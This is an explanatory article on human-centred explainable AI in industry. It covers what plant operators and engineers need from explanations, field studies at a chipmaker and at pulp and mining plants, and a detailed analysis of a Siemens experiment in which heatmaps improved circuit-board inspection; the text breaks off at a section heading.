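# Human-centred explainable AI in industry: trust, autonomy and operator workload

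## What is human-centred explainable AI, and who uses it in a plant?

Explainable AI is a set of methods for showing people how an AI system got from its inputs to its output. In human-centred explainable AI, explanations are designed around the person who has to use that output, and an explanation is good only if it helps that person do the work better. In industry, this person is usually an operator who runs, inspects or supervises production with the help of an AI system. Engineers use the same systems, often for other purposes.

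An inspector on an electronics line is a typical case. A screen shows a photograph of a circuit board next to a picture of a faultless one, with an AI quality score of, say, 62 out of 100. The inspector has about ten seconds to approve or reject the board. Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) recreated this real job for an experiment at a Siemens factory in Switzerland, reported in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*. Workers learned that a score below 90 points to a likely defect and that the AI makes mistakes. A score of 62 therefore suggests a defect, but it doesn't show where on the board the problem is, and dust or a change in the light can produce a wrong score.

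### What plants use AI for

Visual inspection of this kind is probably the most familiar use. On circuit boards, the faults are missing, wrong or faulty components. In *Explainable AI-Driven Quality and Condition Monitoring in Smart Manufacturing*, Ahangar, Farhat and colleagues (2026) tested explanation methods on images of cast pump impellers, where the faults include blowholes, pinholes and burrs. The model usually only flags a suspect item. The inspector makes the decision and is responsible for it, according to *Human-Centered Explainable AI for Process Industries*, a guidebook from EXPLAIN, a 15-partner European research project that ended in 2025.

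Virtual metrology means predicting a product's properties from sensor data instead of measuring them. Chipmakers want it because physical measurement is slow and costly. For example, Mević and Krivić, in *Explainability Requirements for Industry 5.0*, mention the thickness of a thin film, which a model can estimate from process data. Engineers would also like to use such predictions to diagnose the process, but *Streaming Virtual Metrology via Lightweight Adaptation under Temporal Distribution Shifts* (2026) points out that this is difficult when a model doesn't show which sensors influenced the estimate.

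Predictive maintenance uses signals such as vibration, sound and temperature to detect a developing machine fault early enough to plan the repair. Pulp and paper plants have vibration analysts for this. The EXPLAIN Project found that these analysts have difficulty choosing alarm limits and working out where an anomaly comes from. Plants also have few labelled records of past faults for training a model.

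In process control, a model forecasts how a continuous process will develop or suggests settings for it. Operators of a pulp digester, the vessel that cooks wood chips into pulp, may wait several hours to see the effect of a change, so they cannot rely on trial and error. *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (2025) describes a more ambitious design in which an AI agent proposes new settings and a digital twin, a detailed simulation of the plant, tests each one before it reaches the real equipment.

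The newest tools are language-model assistants, which use manuals, maintenance logs and plant data to answer plain-language questions. With ChatCNC, reviewed in *A Multimodal Manufacturing Safety Chatbot* (2025), an operator can ask whether a machine is overheating instead of searching through menus. *Retrieval-based and Fine-tuned LLM Approaches for Industrial Asset Health Monitoring* (2026) argues that in control rooms such models currently work best as a backup and should not run the plant directly.

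The manufacturer GE Vernova has put an explanation tool into two gas power plants. When a turbine trips, meaning that it shuts itself down for protection, an engineer has to trace backwards through the control logic to find what could have triggered the shutdown. One turbine controller contains about 28,000 logic blocks, and the tracing alone can take hours. Fu and Gabriel (2026), in *Deploying a Control-Logic LLM Assistant in Air-Gapped Power Plants*, describe how the tool uses ordinary fixed software to retrieve the path through the logic and a language model to put it into words. The tool cannot change anything in the plant or diagnose the trip. The path contains every programmed condition that could have caused the trip, and the engineer needs sensor readings from the event to find the one that did. Unlike tools for inspection or maintenance, which explain a prediction, this one explains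 only the control logic.

Broadly, an AI assistant is any system that informs, advises or acts alongside an operator, whether or not it uses a language model.

### Interpretable models and post-hoc explanations

Some models, called interpretable models, need no separate explanation. A person with a little training can read the coefficients of a linear regression or follow the branches of a decision tree, which might reject a product if the oven is below 230 °C and the belt is faster than usual. A deep neural network with millions of parameters cannot be read this way, so developers add a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the fact.

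One explanation method fits a simple model that imitates the complex one. Another, SHAP, uses game theory to divide a prediction among the inputs, giving each one a feature-importance score. For images, heatmap methods colour the regions that most influenced the result.

Post-hoc methods share the weakness that a user may have no way of telling whether an explanation matches the process that produced the decision. Sheh and Monteath (2026) argue in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* that any number of explanations can fit a given decision, but only one matches that process.

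Suppose the board that scored 62 has an incomplete solder joint under a connector, because the soldering oven ran too cool. The plant has one model that scores the photograph and another that predicts bad joints from the oven's readings. For a normal board the oven model puts the chance of a bad joint at 5 per cent, and for this one at 70. Four common kinds of explanation would then look roughly like this (all the figures are invented):

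| Explanation | What the inspector sees | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | A red patch over connector J4 | What is wrong there, and why |
| Feature importance | Peak oven temperature +55 points, belt speed +8, humidity +2 | Whether the oven was too hot or too cool |
| Counterfactual | At a peak of 242 °C instead of 226 °C, the chance of a bad joint would have been 9 per cent | Whether a hotter oven would really have saved the joint |
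| Written reason | "Solder under J4 looks incomplete. The oven peaked at 226 °C, below its normal range. Check the last heating zone." | Whether the sentence matches what the models computed |

The feature-importance scores follow SHAP's rule that the contributions must add up to the difference between this prediction and the average one. Here 55, 8 and 2 add up to 65 points, the difference between the average of 5 and this prediction of 70.

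It is easy to read too much into the counterfactual, because it describes how the model's output would change if one input changed, and the model may have learned only a correlation. The EXPLAIN Project ran into the same problem with feature importance scores, which often rest on correlations, while operators think in terms of cause and effect. If belt speed and oven temperature always change together, a model can attribute the effect of the temperature to the belt speed.

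Designers therefore tend to combine methods. The engineering company ABB and the energy company LEAG put several explanations of the same anomaly on one dashboard for power-plant operators in Germany: the sensors that contributed most, the curve the signal should have followed, a similar past case and a written summary.

### What "human-centred" adds

An explanation can be technically correct but useless to the person who gets it. Pereira, Ferreira and Paulo (2026), in *Human-Centricity in Industry 5.0*, give the example of a model that detects worker fatigue. The same calculation could produce two explanations. A data scientist may be content to learn that "variable X1 drives fatigue", but the worker needs an instruction, such as to lower the bench so that they reach overhead less.

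In the human-centred sense, an explanation is good if it helps a particular person in a particular job act better than they would without it. A heatmap may be enough for the inspector, who only has to find the joint, but not for the engineer who has to fix the oven. One person whom Mević and Krivić interviewed at the chipmaker Infineon wanted the system to show them "where to look for the error". Because this depends on the user, a developer cannot establish the quality of an explanation by studying the model alone. Even full access to a model's workings does not help someone who cannot interpret them in the time available.

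The usefulness of an explanation depends much more on accuracy in a plant than it does with a service robot, though accuracy alone is not enough. Sheh and Monteath accept that a person puzzled by a service robot's detour may be better off with a reason that is easy to understand than with the accurate one. They reject that trade-off for correcting faults and for critical systems, both of which are common in industry. For example, an inspector given a convincing but false reason would send the technician to the wrong heater.

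### A ladder of explanation depth

Explanation depth is how much of the evidence, reasons, uncertainty and expected consequences behind an output the system shows. For the circuit board, the rungs of the ladder might be these:

1. **Output.** The board scores 62.
2. **Evidence.** The low score comes from the area around connector J4, and the oven peaked at 226 °C.
3. **Reasons.** Solder flows poorly at that temperature, which fits the gap in the image.
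4. **Uncertainty.** The chance of a bad joint is 70 per cent, and the training data contained few boards of this type.
5. **Consequences.** If the oven stays as it is, more boards from this batch will probably fail. A higher setting should bring the rate down within fifteen minutes.

The step from evidence to reasons is larger than it looks. Many post-hoc methods identify which inputs mattered without showing how the model used them, and a heatmap is one of these. (Sheh and Monteath, who draw this distinction, use the word "depth" more narrowly, for whether an explanation reaches back to how the model learned from its training data.)

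Real messages do not always follow the levels in order. *IOGRUCloud* (2026), a climate-control platform for indoor farming, gives a three-line sample recommendation to lower the night temperature by 1.5 °C. The message includes a reason tied to the week of flowering, a count of 23 comparable growing cycles and a confidence of 76 per cent, but it leaves out what will happen to the crop if the grower ignores the advice.

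A single percentage also doesn't show where the doubt lies. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), an American report mainly about military operations, separates doubt about the data (a sensor may be faulty or late), the interpretation, the forecast, and whether the chosen action will work. An operator who suspects the sensor can check it, while one who doubts the forecast might instead make a smaller change and watch the results more closely.

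The report also distinguishes transparency, which for displays means a live view of what a system is doing and is about to do, from explanation, which covers the reasons for what it has done. Its committee holds that people generally cannot absorb long explanations when workload is high, and that these belong in calmer periods, before a decision or after the action. This is expert judgement from outside industry, but an operator with ten seconds per board would not have time to read five rungs of explanation for each one.

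### Trust, reliance, workload and situation awareness

Trust is an operator's attitude towards a system, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. Reliance is whether the operator follows the system's advice. The two do not always match. An inspector may distrust a quality score but follow it anyway because the line is moving. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, conclude from the experimental literature that trust scores do not show whether people rely on AI at the right moments.

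An inspector can rely on the system too much or too little. Over-reliance means following wrong advice, as when dust lowers a good board's score to 62 and the inspector rejects the board because of the score. Disregard, which Raees and Papangelis call under-reliance, means rejecting or ignoring correct advice, as when the low score reflects a bad joint and the inspector passes the board anyway. The overall rate of agreement cannot distinguish good judgement from either error. A person who follows every recommendation of a highly accurate system will usually do well but will miss all of its mistakes. Researchers have devised several competing measures to address this problem.

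Workload is the mental effort and time that a task demands. Researchers measure it with rating scales, response times, or the drop in people's performance when they are given a second task. The most common scale is NASA-TLX, a short questionnaire from aviation. Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Neither Replacement nor Panacea*, used it to compare a language-model chat with a dashboard among 134 industrial decision-makers. The chat reduced reported workload, but the advantage shrank as the tasks became more complex. Critics object that the scale was not designed for modern digital interfaces, so its ratings are more informative alongside times and error counts.

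Situation awareness means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. For example, a control-room operator notices that pressure is rising, realises that a valve has stuck, and expects a shutdown within minutes unless someone intervenes. An explanation can support any of these three steps, but a feature-importance score mostly helps with understanding. Anticipation is the hard part with the pulp digester because of its delay of several hours, and a list of influential sensors helps little with that.

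### Four steps of autonomy

The degree of autonomy is how far a system can go from informing to acting without a person's consent. Four steps cover most plants:

1. **Informs.** The system reports that the oven is running cool.
2. **Recommends.** It proposes a peak of 242 °C, and the operator makes the change.
3. **Acts with consent.** It prepares the change and carries it out once the operator approves.
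4. **Acts and reports.** It makes the change by itself and notifies the operator afterwards.

Engineers already use finer scales. *IOGRUCloud* has four levels, adapted from an existing industrial scheme, starting with alerts and then recommendations with a confidence score. *A-CPES* (2026), a framework for AI agents in energy systems, sorts five modes by where a person can stop the system's decisions before they take effect outside it. A person may review a day-ahead plan over hours or days, or approve the dispatch of power at checkpoints minutes to hours apart. In the mode with the least human control, the system signs commitments that nobody can withdraw, and people can only audit them later.

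The Siemens quality score and the GE Vernova tool are both on the first step. A step applies to a task rather than a whole system, so one system can be on several steps at once. The same software might adjust a cooling fan on its own, request approval before it adjusts the oven, and only raise an alarm about a worn bearing.

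## What do operators and engineers want an AI system to explain?

Since the value of an explanation depends on the person who uses it, researchers have begun to ask people who work in plants what they need. Their samples are small. The main field studies involved four engineers at a chipmaker, 14 control-room operators in copper mining and pulp production, and 12 pulp operators who helped design an interface. The two pulp studies share an author and probably a company, so they are not fully independent.

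The answers still overlap a good deal. People wanted to know where the problem was, whether the system was working properly at that moment, and what would happen if they changed a setting. Feature-importance scores, the standard output of much explanation software, only partly answer these questions.

### Engineers at a chipmaker

Mević and Krivić interviewed four engineers at Infineon in person, for about 15 minutes each. Two were process engineers, who keep the equipment within specification from day to day, and two were development engineers, who work out new recipes (the settings for a production step). The four had been with the company for between 18 months and 25 years. They hardly used AI in their daily work, so they mostly described what they would want from a system they did not yet have.

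The process engineers wanted to know what was currently wrong and where to look, not how the model works, so they asked to see which inputs the system uses and whether their values are within limits. They also wanted to know whether the system had detected a maintenance job, a changed recipe or a switch to another product. This matters because a machine may give unusual but harmless readings after maintenance, and a model with no record of the job may raise a false alarm.

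The development engineers did want a basic understanding of the algorithm, so they could judge how far to rely on it. They asked for a confidence score with each prediction and wanted to know whether the model had enough data on similar cases. They also wanted to ask how changing certain parameters would affect the product. Their job involves trying new settings, for which a model has the least data.

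The interviewees also asked for defined limits or an outside check to confirm that the system was working correctly, and for an email alert when it needed checking again. For a model that estimates film thickness, the limits might be a temperature range and a list of machines. The system should mark any estimate outside these limits as unchecked. A confidence score can't replace the limits, because a model can produce a high-confidence estimate for conditions absent from its training data.

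None of this would have persuaded the interviewees to hand over decisions at once. One would first run the AI in parallel with the existing human-supervised procedure and compare the results. Another suggested that several years of correct predictions would justify confidence. A parallel trial is simple to arrange for film thickness. The model estimates the thickness, technicians measure the film as before, and engineers compare the two numbers. The comparison shows how often the model is right, which an explanation of one prediction cannot do, but the plant saves nothing on measurement until the trial is over.

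With only two people in each role, the differences between the roles may just be differences between individuals. Mević is also affiliated with Infineon, and one interviewer conducted all four conversations. All four interviewees called explainability essential, but this means little because the questions included "Would you like to know how AI systems make decisions?", to which few people would answer no. More interestingly, nobody asked for feature-importance scores, although these are well established in virtual metrology. But the interview questions didn't present any, and some interviewees may not have known they existed.

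### Operators at a copper mine and a pulp mill

The EXPLAIN Project went further and gave operators a working prototype. *Human-Centered Explainable-Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Zhang, Brorsson et al., 2024) reports what the operators said about it, while *Assessing Explainability in Time Series Models* (Brorsson, Zhang et al., 2024) focuses on the evaluation methods. Both papers describe the same dashboard and a sample of eight mining and six pulp operators, and the first refers readers to the second for the method. They almost certainly cover the same 14 sessions, so they count as one study.

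At the mine, the prototype forecast the result of flotation, in which air bubbles carry copper minerals to the surface of a tank. At the mill it forecast Kappa, a measure of how much lignin, the substance that binds wood fibres together, is left in the pulp. The dashboard had four views:

- **Forecast:** a curve of the predicted value.
- **Precision:** bands based on how accurate past forecasts had been.
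- **Feature importance:** a matrix with a weight for each sensor.
- **Sensor data:** the history of any sensor the operator selected, with the moments that had counted most in the forecast.

The forecasting network calculates the weights itself as it works, so they are not post-hoc explanations in the strict sense.

For safety reasons, the sessions took place outside the control room, with one operator and two facilitators at a time. The facilitators revealed the views one by one and asked the operator to say aloud what each showed. They held back their own explanation, which revealed misunderstandings. Later they covered a new forecast with a piece of paper and asked the operator to predict it from the explanations. This exercise, called forward simulation, tests whether explanations help people predict the model's output. Interview questions and a five-point questionnaire covered satisfaction.

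Most operators did not understand the importance matrix at first glance, but they did use it to decide which sensors to open first. It confused them when they looked to it for reasons. Operators with little knowledge of AI assumed that an important sensor was a cause, and at the pulp mill they were puzzled that Kappa was important for forecasting Kappa. In forecasting, the current value is often the best clue to the next one, but it does not tell an operator why Kappa is rising.

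At the mine, the matrix included inputs that exist only in the model and that operators never work with, such as the day of the month. A few people understood the matrix but disagreed with its ranking.

Operators found it hard to see why a sensor had received its score, even after looking through the sensor histories. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people judge a process by combinations of signals and the causal links between them. Operators normally plot several variables on one chart and look for a familiar pattern, such as a rise in cooking temperature followed by a fall in Kappa. Separate scores for each sensor don't show how the variables change together.

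The H-factor combines cooking time and temperature in a single number. As with the soldering oven, the operator could not tell from a high score for the H-factor whether the H-factor itself is too high or too low. Pereira and colleagues see this problem across manufacturing and attribute it to the lack of an established method for turning a model's output into instructions for a particular role.

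The results were similar when the forecasts were covered. Only about four operators used the explanations to make their prediction, and they had already shown a better understanding of them. (The paper reports two of seven at the mill and two of six at the mine, which does not match its stated sample of six and eight.) The others looked at the sensors they use every day. They may not have understood the explanations, or may not have needed them, since predicting the process is part of their job. An operator who predicts the process well will also match the model's forecast whenever the model is right. Brorsson and colleagues therefore recommend using a balance of correct and incorrect forecasts in such tests.

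Some misunderstandings concerned the system as a whole. Most operators thought the model adjusted the important features by itself to get better results, and a few thought it could change the process directly, for instance by adding reagents at the mine. It could only forecast. Both plants have many automatic controllers, and the operators seem to have assumed the prototype was one too. This mistake could be serious, because someone who believes the system is already correcting Kappa may wait instead of stepping in.

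Some operators also misread the precision bands as the range in which Kappa or copper recovery should stay. Even after the facilitators had corrected this, operators generally did not use the bands to judge a forecast. The engineers at Infineon had asked for this kind of information. They do a different job, but the contrast suggests that a request for uncertainty figures doesn't guarantee that anyone will use them. Operators may also blame the wrong component when a display is confusing, since, according to ITEA's *EXPLAIN guidebook*, they often do not separate a model from its explanation.

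Zhang and colleagues conclude that feature importance alone is not enough. The repeated misreadings support this conclusion, but the study had no comparison group given another type of explanation, and it did not measure operators' decisions. The dashboard also contributed to the problem. Operators had to scroll between sensors and remember the values, and all eight at the mine struggled to find the right information because sensors they normally rely on were missing. A better dashboard would probably have made the scores more useful, but the scores still would not have identified causes.

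The EXPLAIN project kept working on the flotation tool. A summary by ITEA, the European research cluster behind the project, titled *Human-centric, explainable AI for process industries*, lists the tool among four prototypes that reached technology readiness level 6 or higher. Level 6 roughly means that a prototype has been demonstrated under realistic conditions. The rating measures technical maturity, so a tool can reach it without improving anyone's decisions.

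### Asking "what if?"

In *eXplainable AI Interfaces With (and for) Expert Operators*, Hashmati, Wärnberg and colleagues (2025) gave pulp operators a chance to design a better AI interface. The researchers interviewed five operators in the control room of a paper mill, held workshops with six, and had three newcomers try a clickable prototype. Twelve people took part, some in more than one phase. The researchers originally wanted to find out how operators could correct an AI forecast of Kappa.

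In the interviews, operators asked for short, direct exchanges with the AI, much like those with a colleague but without the need for tact. The researchers then brought paper mock-ups to the workshops, including a form for rating forecasts, which was not a success. One operator objected that such feedback was "only useful for the AI" and would last only if it helped the people running the process.

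The operators preferred an interactive forecast graph. They would drag a planned action on to it, such as a change in the H-factor, or a disturbance, such as wetter wood chips, and the system would recalculate the forecast. This would show the operator what the change might do and give the developers information that the sensors had not captured. "Today we guess a lot," said one operator who tried the prototype. Operators also considered a list of the sensors used for the forecast essential, and they wanted statistics showing whether their feedback had improved the model.

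The study is good evidence that operators like the idea, but not that it works, because the three evaluations used a mock-up and lasted about 45 minutes each. The recommended design also forecasts only 90 minutes ahead. Because the digester has a long delay, the forecast would end before most of a change's effect appeared.

A more serious problem is that a what-if forecast, like any counterfactual, may rest on a correlation rather than a cause. Operators cook the pulp harder when they expect too much lignin. In the plant's records, a high H-factor may therefore go together with a high Kappa, even though more cooking lowers Kappa. A model trained on those records could predict that raising the H-factor will raise Kappa, and an operator who trusted this forecast would adjust the cooking in the wrong direction. The same flaw in an importance score would probably only puzzle the operator, so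 causal accuracy matters more when an explanation guides action more directly.

Some experimental evidence from outside the plant supports explanations of this type. In *The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making* (2025), counterfactual explanations improved people's performance with a system that predicts how a business process will unfold. The benefit was greatest among participants who had been told the AI's accuracy was low.

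### Working back from the decision

Interviews produce lists of wishes, and a designer still has to decide what belongs on the screen. Sanneman and Shah (2022), in *The Situation Awareness Framework for Explainable AI (SAFE-AI) and Human Factors Considerations*, propose to derive the content from the decisions a person has to make. They build on the three parts of situation awareness and give each a matching kind of explanation:

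1. **Perception:** what the system did or is doing, including its inputs and outputs.
2. **Comprehension:** why it did so, and what that means for its goals.
3. **Projection:** what it will do next, what it would do in other circumstances, and what would have to change for a different result.

To work out what an explanation should contain, an analyst can use goal-directed task analysis, a method from earlier work on situation awareness. The analyst lists the person's goals, divides them into sub-goals and identifies the decisions each sub-goal requires. The analyst then notes what the person must perceive, understand and predict to make each decision. Information that doesn't help with any of these decisions is left off the screen, because excess information can harm performance.

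Sanneman and Shah illustrate this with a planetary rover. The engineer who monitors the rover's health and the scientist who follows its research receive different information because they make different decisions. For the battery, the engineer needs to know the current charge, how much power the drive to the next site will take, and whether enough will remain for the work there. A skilled engineer could sometimes work out the third from the first two, but the calculation is often too complex for the time available, and then the system should supply the answer.

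When people ask why something happened, they usually want to know why it happened instead of something else, so the designer has to work out which alternative they have in mind. An operator who asks why an alarm went off may want to know why it went off today but not yesterday, when the readings looked much the same.

This invented example applies the method to an alarm on a paper machine. The alarm shows a 60 per cent risk of a web break within 20 minutes. The web is the continuous sheet of paper running through the machine, and if it tears, production stops until the crew has cleared the machine and threaded a new sheet. The vacuum in a press roll has fallen, so the press is removing less water, and the wetter sheet is weaker.

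The operator's goal is to keep the machine running without a break. That involves deciding whether the alarm is real, where to send a technician, and whether to slow the machine down. The resulting requirements are as follows:

| Decision | The operator must perceive | The operator must understand | The operator must predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the alarm real? | The risk (60 per cent, usually 5), the press vacuum (45 kPa, usually 60), and any faulty or delayed sensor | Why the risk is higher than an hour ago, and whether engineers have checked the model for this grade of paper | How the risk will develop if nobody acts |
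| Where is the fault? | Which roll is affected and when its vacuum began to fall | How low vacuum leads to a weak sheet, and why a change in the pulp is a less likely cause | What the technician should find at the vacuum pump if this diagnosis is right |
| Slow the machine? | The current speed, and the fact that the system has not changed any setting | Why a lower speed helps: the press has longer to remove water | The risk of a break and the lost output at the lower speed |

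Several of these entries come directly from the field studies. The paper-grade check reflects the demand at Infineon for validity limits, and the reminder that the system has changed nothing addresses the mistaken belief at the mine and the mill.

The alarm might read: "Web-break risk 60 per cent in the next 20 minutes. Vacuum in press roll 2 has fallen to 45 kPa since 14:10 and the sheet is too wet. Check the vacuum pump. Slowing the machine by 5 per cent should cut the risk to about 25 per cent. No settings have been changed." Anyone who wants the remaining items could open them from the alarm.

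A feature-importance display would rank press vacuum, sheet moisture and machine speed by their influence on the model's output. This would help with part of the second decision, but it would not show the operator that the vacuum is too low or what to do about it.

The right-hand column is the hardest to fill honestly. A model trained only to recognise the conditions that precede a break may have no sound basis for predicting the effect of a lower speed. The plant would need a simulation, an engineering rule or a record of past slowdowns. If it has none of these, the alarm should leave the prediction out.

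SAFE-AI is a proposal and the rover is an illustration, so neither is evidence that explanations derived this way lead to better work. The analyst must also learn from operators which decisions they face, but operators can probably describe those decisions better than they can specify explanations from a system they have never used. The framework includes a test in which researchers stop a simulated task at random moments and ask people what is happening, why, and what will happen next. Sanneman and Shah say that good answers support good performance but do not guarantee it.

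### Why asking people is not enough

Interviews with a handful of people will miss some needs. Klünder (2025), in *How to Elicit Explainability Requirements?*, compared methods for identifying these needs among employees who used personnel-management software at a German IT consulting company. Eighteen interviews produced the most distinct needs per participant for the time spent. An online survey of 188 people produced more needs overall, with many duplicates. Klünder recommends using both methods, which none of the three field studies did.

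Collecting more answers from users does not necessarily make it easier to choose a design. *Assessing stakeholder perspectives on the explainability of AI solutions* (Heider, Albrecht and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of all 11 production planners for a large manufacturer's German sites, who were about to get a new planning system. Six said they would not trust a schedule repaired after a late delivery without additional information, and eight said the same about routine daily planning. Eight planners wanted a detailed description of the algorithms, yet nine wanted everything about the search for a schedule to fit into a tooltip, the small box that appears when the cursor rests on an item.

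The two wishes may be compatible if planners want the full description once, during training, and a line or two every day after that. In *Using Large Language Models and Knowledge Graphs to Improve the Interpretability* (2026), users of a manufacturing assistant also preferred a short summary first, with further detail optional. Heider and colleagues acknowledge that a questionnaire cannot settle such questions, and that someone would have to build the different versions and measure their effects.

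People may also be satisfied with explanations that don't help them. In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) asked 189 online participants to choose the age at which fictional people should claim Social Security, the American state pension, to receive the largest total payout. Everyone practised on ten cases and saw the correct answers. One group also received explanations with useful new information, another received explanations that added nothing, and a third received none. All three groups then worked through ten more cases without help.

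Participants who had seen useful explanations made smaller errors than those who had seen empty ones, but not significantly smaller errors than those who had seen none. They earned higher accuracy bonuses than both groups. Empty explanations were no better than none, yet participants rated the useful and the empty explanations as equally satisfying. Nearly all participants were beginners at the task, and an experienced operator might notice an empty explanation sooner. Still, the result is a good reason not to treat an interviewee's satisfaction as proof that an explanation works.

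Preferences can still give some indication of which explanations help. In *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability* (2025), 30 mostly young participants preferred explanations in words to feature-importance maps and decision trees, and performed better with words than with the maps. But individual preference was a poor guide to performance, since people who liked the maps best did not do best with them. Decision trees, the least popular format, led to fewer mistakes in a row.

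One reason for such mismatches may be that people like to have their views confirmed. Participants in *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (2025), also a study outside industry, favoured explanations they could easily accept given what they already knew or believed. This complicates a suggestion from the EXPLAIN studies, in which Zhang and colleagues argue that an explanation built around the variables operators consider essential gives them a basis for judging a forecast, even if the model relies on other variables. Operators would probably welcome such an explanation, but it would mislead them if it implied that the model had used those variables. A safer design would show the familiar sensors as ordinary plant data and separately list the inputs the model used for the forecast.

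## Do explanations help factory workers make better decisions?

Explanations have helped workers in at least one real inspection job. At the Siemens factory, workers who saw a heatmap next to the AI's quality score made far fewer mistakes than colleagues who saw only the score, and worked just as fast. Most of the gain came from following correct advice that they would otherwise have rejected. In studies from other fields, however, explanations have added little to AI advice on average. Much seems to depend on whether a person can check the advice quickly, which is easy with a visible defect but hard with a recommended change to a chemical process.

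### The Siemens experiment

Senoner and colleagues ran the experiment over ten days in the summer of 2021 and published it in December 2024. All 56 workers available on one shift took part, including quality engineers and team leaders. Each had 35 minutes to judge 200 photographs of circuit boards, 172 faultless and 28 defective. Half the workers, chosen at random, saw only the quality score and the reference picture of a faultless board, while the other half also saw a heatmap.

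The AI learned from 200 images of faultless boards and scored each new photograph by its similarity to them. On the heatmap, areas that differed from a faultless board appeared in yellow or red and the rest in blue. Both groups saw the same AI scores, so apart from chance, any difference in their results came from the heatmap.

The researchers excluded six workers who ran out of time, one who approved every board and one who performed far worse than the rest. That left 22 workers with the score alone and 26 with the heatmap. They had almost 14 years of experience on average.

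The main measure was balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faultless boards a worker approves and the share of defective boards the worker rejects. Ordinary accuracy would overrate a careless inspector, since someone who approved every board would score 86 per cent on it but 50 per cent on balanced accuracy.

| | Score only | Score and heatmap | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 95.6% |
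| Defective boards found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 92.9% |
| Time per board | 5.0 seconds | 4.9 seconds | – |

The heatmap improved balanced accuracy by 7.7 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 3.3 to 12.0). It is therefore fairly certain that the heatmap helps with this task, though the exact size of the benefit is uncertain.

The heatmap may even have saved some time. According to the preprint by Senoner and colleagues, five of the six workers who ran out of time were given only the score, so excluding them removed some of the slowest people from the score-only group. The exclusions do not explain the gain in accuracy, which was 8.1 points with all 56 workers included.

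The setting was realistic, since the workers did a familiar task on a copy of their usual screen. But the experiment took place at one factory in one session, so it is unclear whether the benefit would last for months. One board in seven was defective, a higher rate than inspectors normally see. The workers also didn't know how accurate the AI was. If they had known that it judged 195 of the 200 boards correctly, they might have followed its score more often even without a heatmap, but the experiment had no group that could test this.

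The study also has commercial ties. One researcher received funding from Siemens, and the published paper lists a current address at EthonAI, a Zurich company that sells AI software to manufacturers. However, the researchers registered their hypotheses and exclusion rules in advance, which left them less room to choose a favourable analysis.

### Where the gain came from

On its own, the AI judged 195 of the 200 boards correctly. It rejected three faultless boards and missed two defective ones. A heatmap could help workers to accept the AI's correct judgments, to overrule its wrong ones, or both.

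Workers who saw only the score followed 93.5 per cent of the correct predictions, while those who had the heatmap followed 98.6 per cent. Over 195 boards, that is about 13 mistaken overrides per worker without the heatmap and three with it. Workers overruled 86.4 per cent of the wrong predictions without the heatmap and 96.9 per cent with it, a difference of only half a board over five boards. About 95 per cent of the gain therefore came from workers overruling fewer correct predictions.

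Based on the published rates, workers who saw only the score missed an average of about five defective boards each, at least four of which the AI had correctly flagged. They also rejected an average of about eight faultless boards each, at least seven of which the AI had given a good score. Workers with the heatmap missed about two defective boards and rejected fewer than one faultless board on average.

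A heatmap helps with a defective board because it shows workers where to look. On a faultless board the heatmap is mostly blue, which may have reassured workers who would otherwise have mistaken a harmless mark for a defect.

Workers who saw only the AI's score made about 13 errors each, while the AI alone made five. Workers with the heatmap made about three, and 19 of the 26 had a higher balanced accuracy than the AI. The heatmap group found almost exactly the same share of defects as the AI, and improved on it mainly by keeping good boards that it would have thrown away.

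These results are for an AI that was right 97.5 per cent of the time. The evidence on wrong predictions comes from only five boards, the same for every worker, so we can infer little from it about how heatmaps would work with an AI that often makes mistakes. Senoner and colleagues mention an earlier medical experiment in which explanations improved accuracy by only 1.5 percentage points. Its participants had seen a deliberately biased AI, and the researchers suggest that this may have damaged their trust.

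Workers with the heatmap also rated the AI's performance relative to their expectations at an average of 6.1 out of 7, while those without it rated the same AI at 5.0. A better opinion of the AI helps when nearly all its advice is correct, but it could encourage over-reliance on a less accurate system.

### The same comparison with other people

Senoner and colleagues also tested heatmaps on 113 radiologists in the United States, who looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, and on 288 online participants, who did the circuit-board task with no background in it. Heatmaps improved balanced accuracy from 79.1 to 83.8 per cent for the radiologists and from 81.4 to 87.6 per cent for the online participants.

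The table below gives the published rates as errors per person. In each pair, the first number is for people who had only the score, and the second is for people who also had the heatmap.

| | Siemens workers (200 boards) | Online participants (200 boards) | Radiologists (50 X-rays) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions overruled | 12.7 → 2.7 | 13.8 → 9.4 | 12.4 → 8.1 |
| Wrong predictions followed | 0.7 → 0.2 | 1.7 → 1.0 | 2.1 → 2.5 |
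| All errors | 13.4 → 2.9 | 15.6 → 10.4 | 14.5 → 10.5 |
| Errors by the AI alone | 5 | 5 | 5 |

In all three experiments, most of the benefit came from people overruling correct predictions less often. The radiologists differed from the other two groups in how they handled wrong predictions. Those with heatmaps overruled 50.8 per cent of them, and those without overruled 57.7 per cent. The gap is a third of an X-ray per radiologist, and the paper reports no significance test for it, so it may well be due to chance. But the radiologists showed no sign of the improvement that occurred at Siemens.

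The heatmaps didn't help the radiologists find more lesions either, as both groups found 90.4 per cent of them. The benefit was fewer false alarms. Radiologists with only the score saw a lesion in about 14 of the 43 X-rays that had none, and those with heatmaps did so in about ten. (Their balanced accuracy of 83.8 per cent was slightly above the AI's 82.2, even though they made twice as many errors. With so few lesions in the set, missing one costs as much as about six false alarms.)

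One likely reason for the difference is that faultless boards of one type all look the same, so an inspector can compare any suspicious spot with the reference picture, whereas healthy chests vary a lot from patient to patient. The heatmaps also showed different things. The Siemens heatmap marked places where a board differed from a good one, while the X-ray heatmap marked the regions that had most influenced a neural network, which did not necessarily contain a lesion. The radiologist still had the difficult task of deciding whether a faint shadow in the red patch was a lesion.

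The online experiment also had a group of 142 people who worked without any AI and reached 72.4 per cent. The score therefore added nine percentage points for beginners, and the heatmap another six. The score's effect on the factory workers cannot be calculated, because all of them had it.

### Why some advice is easier to check

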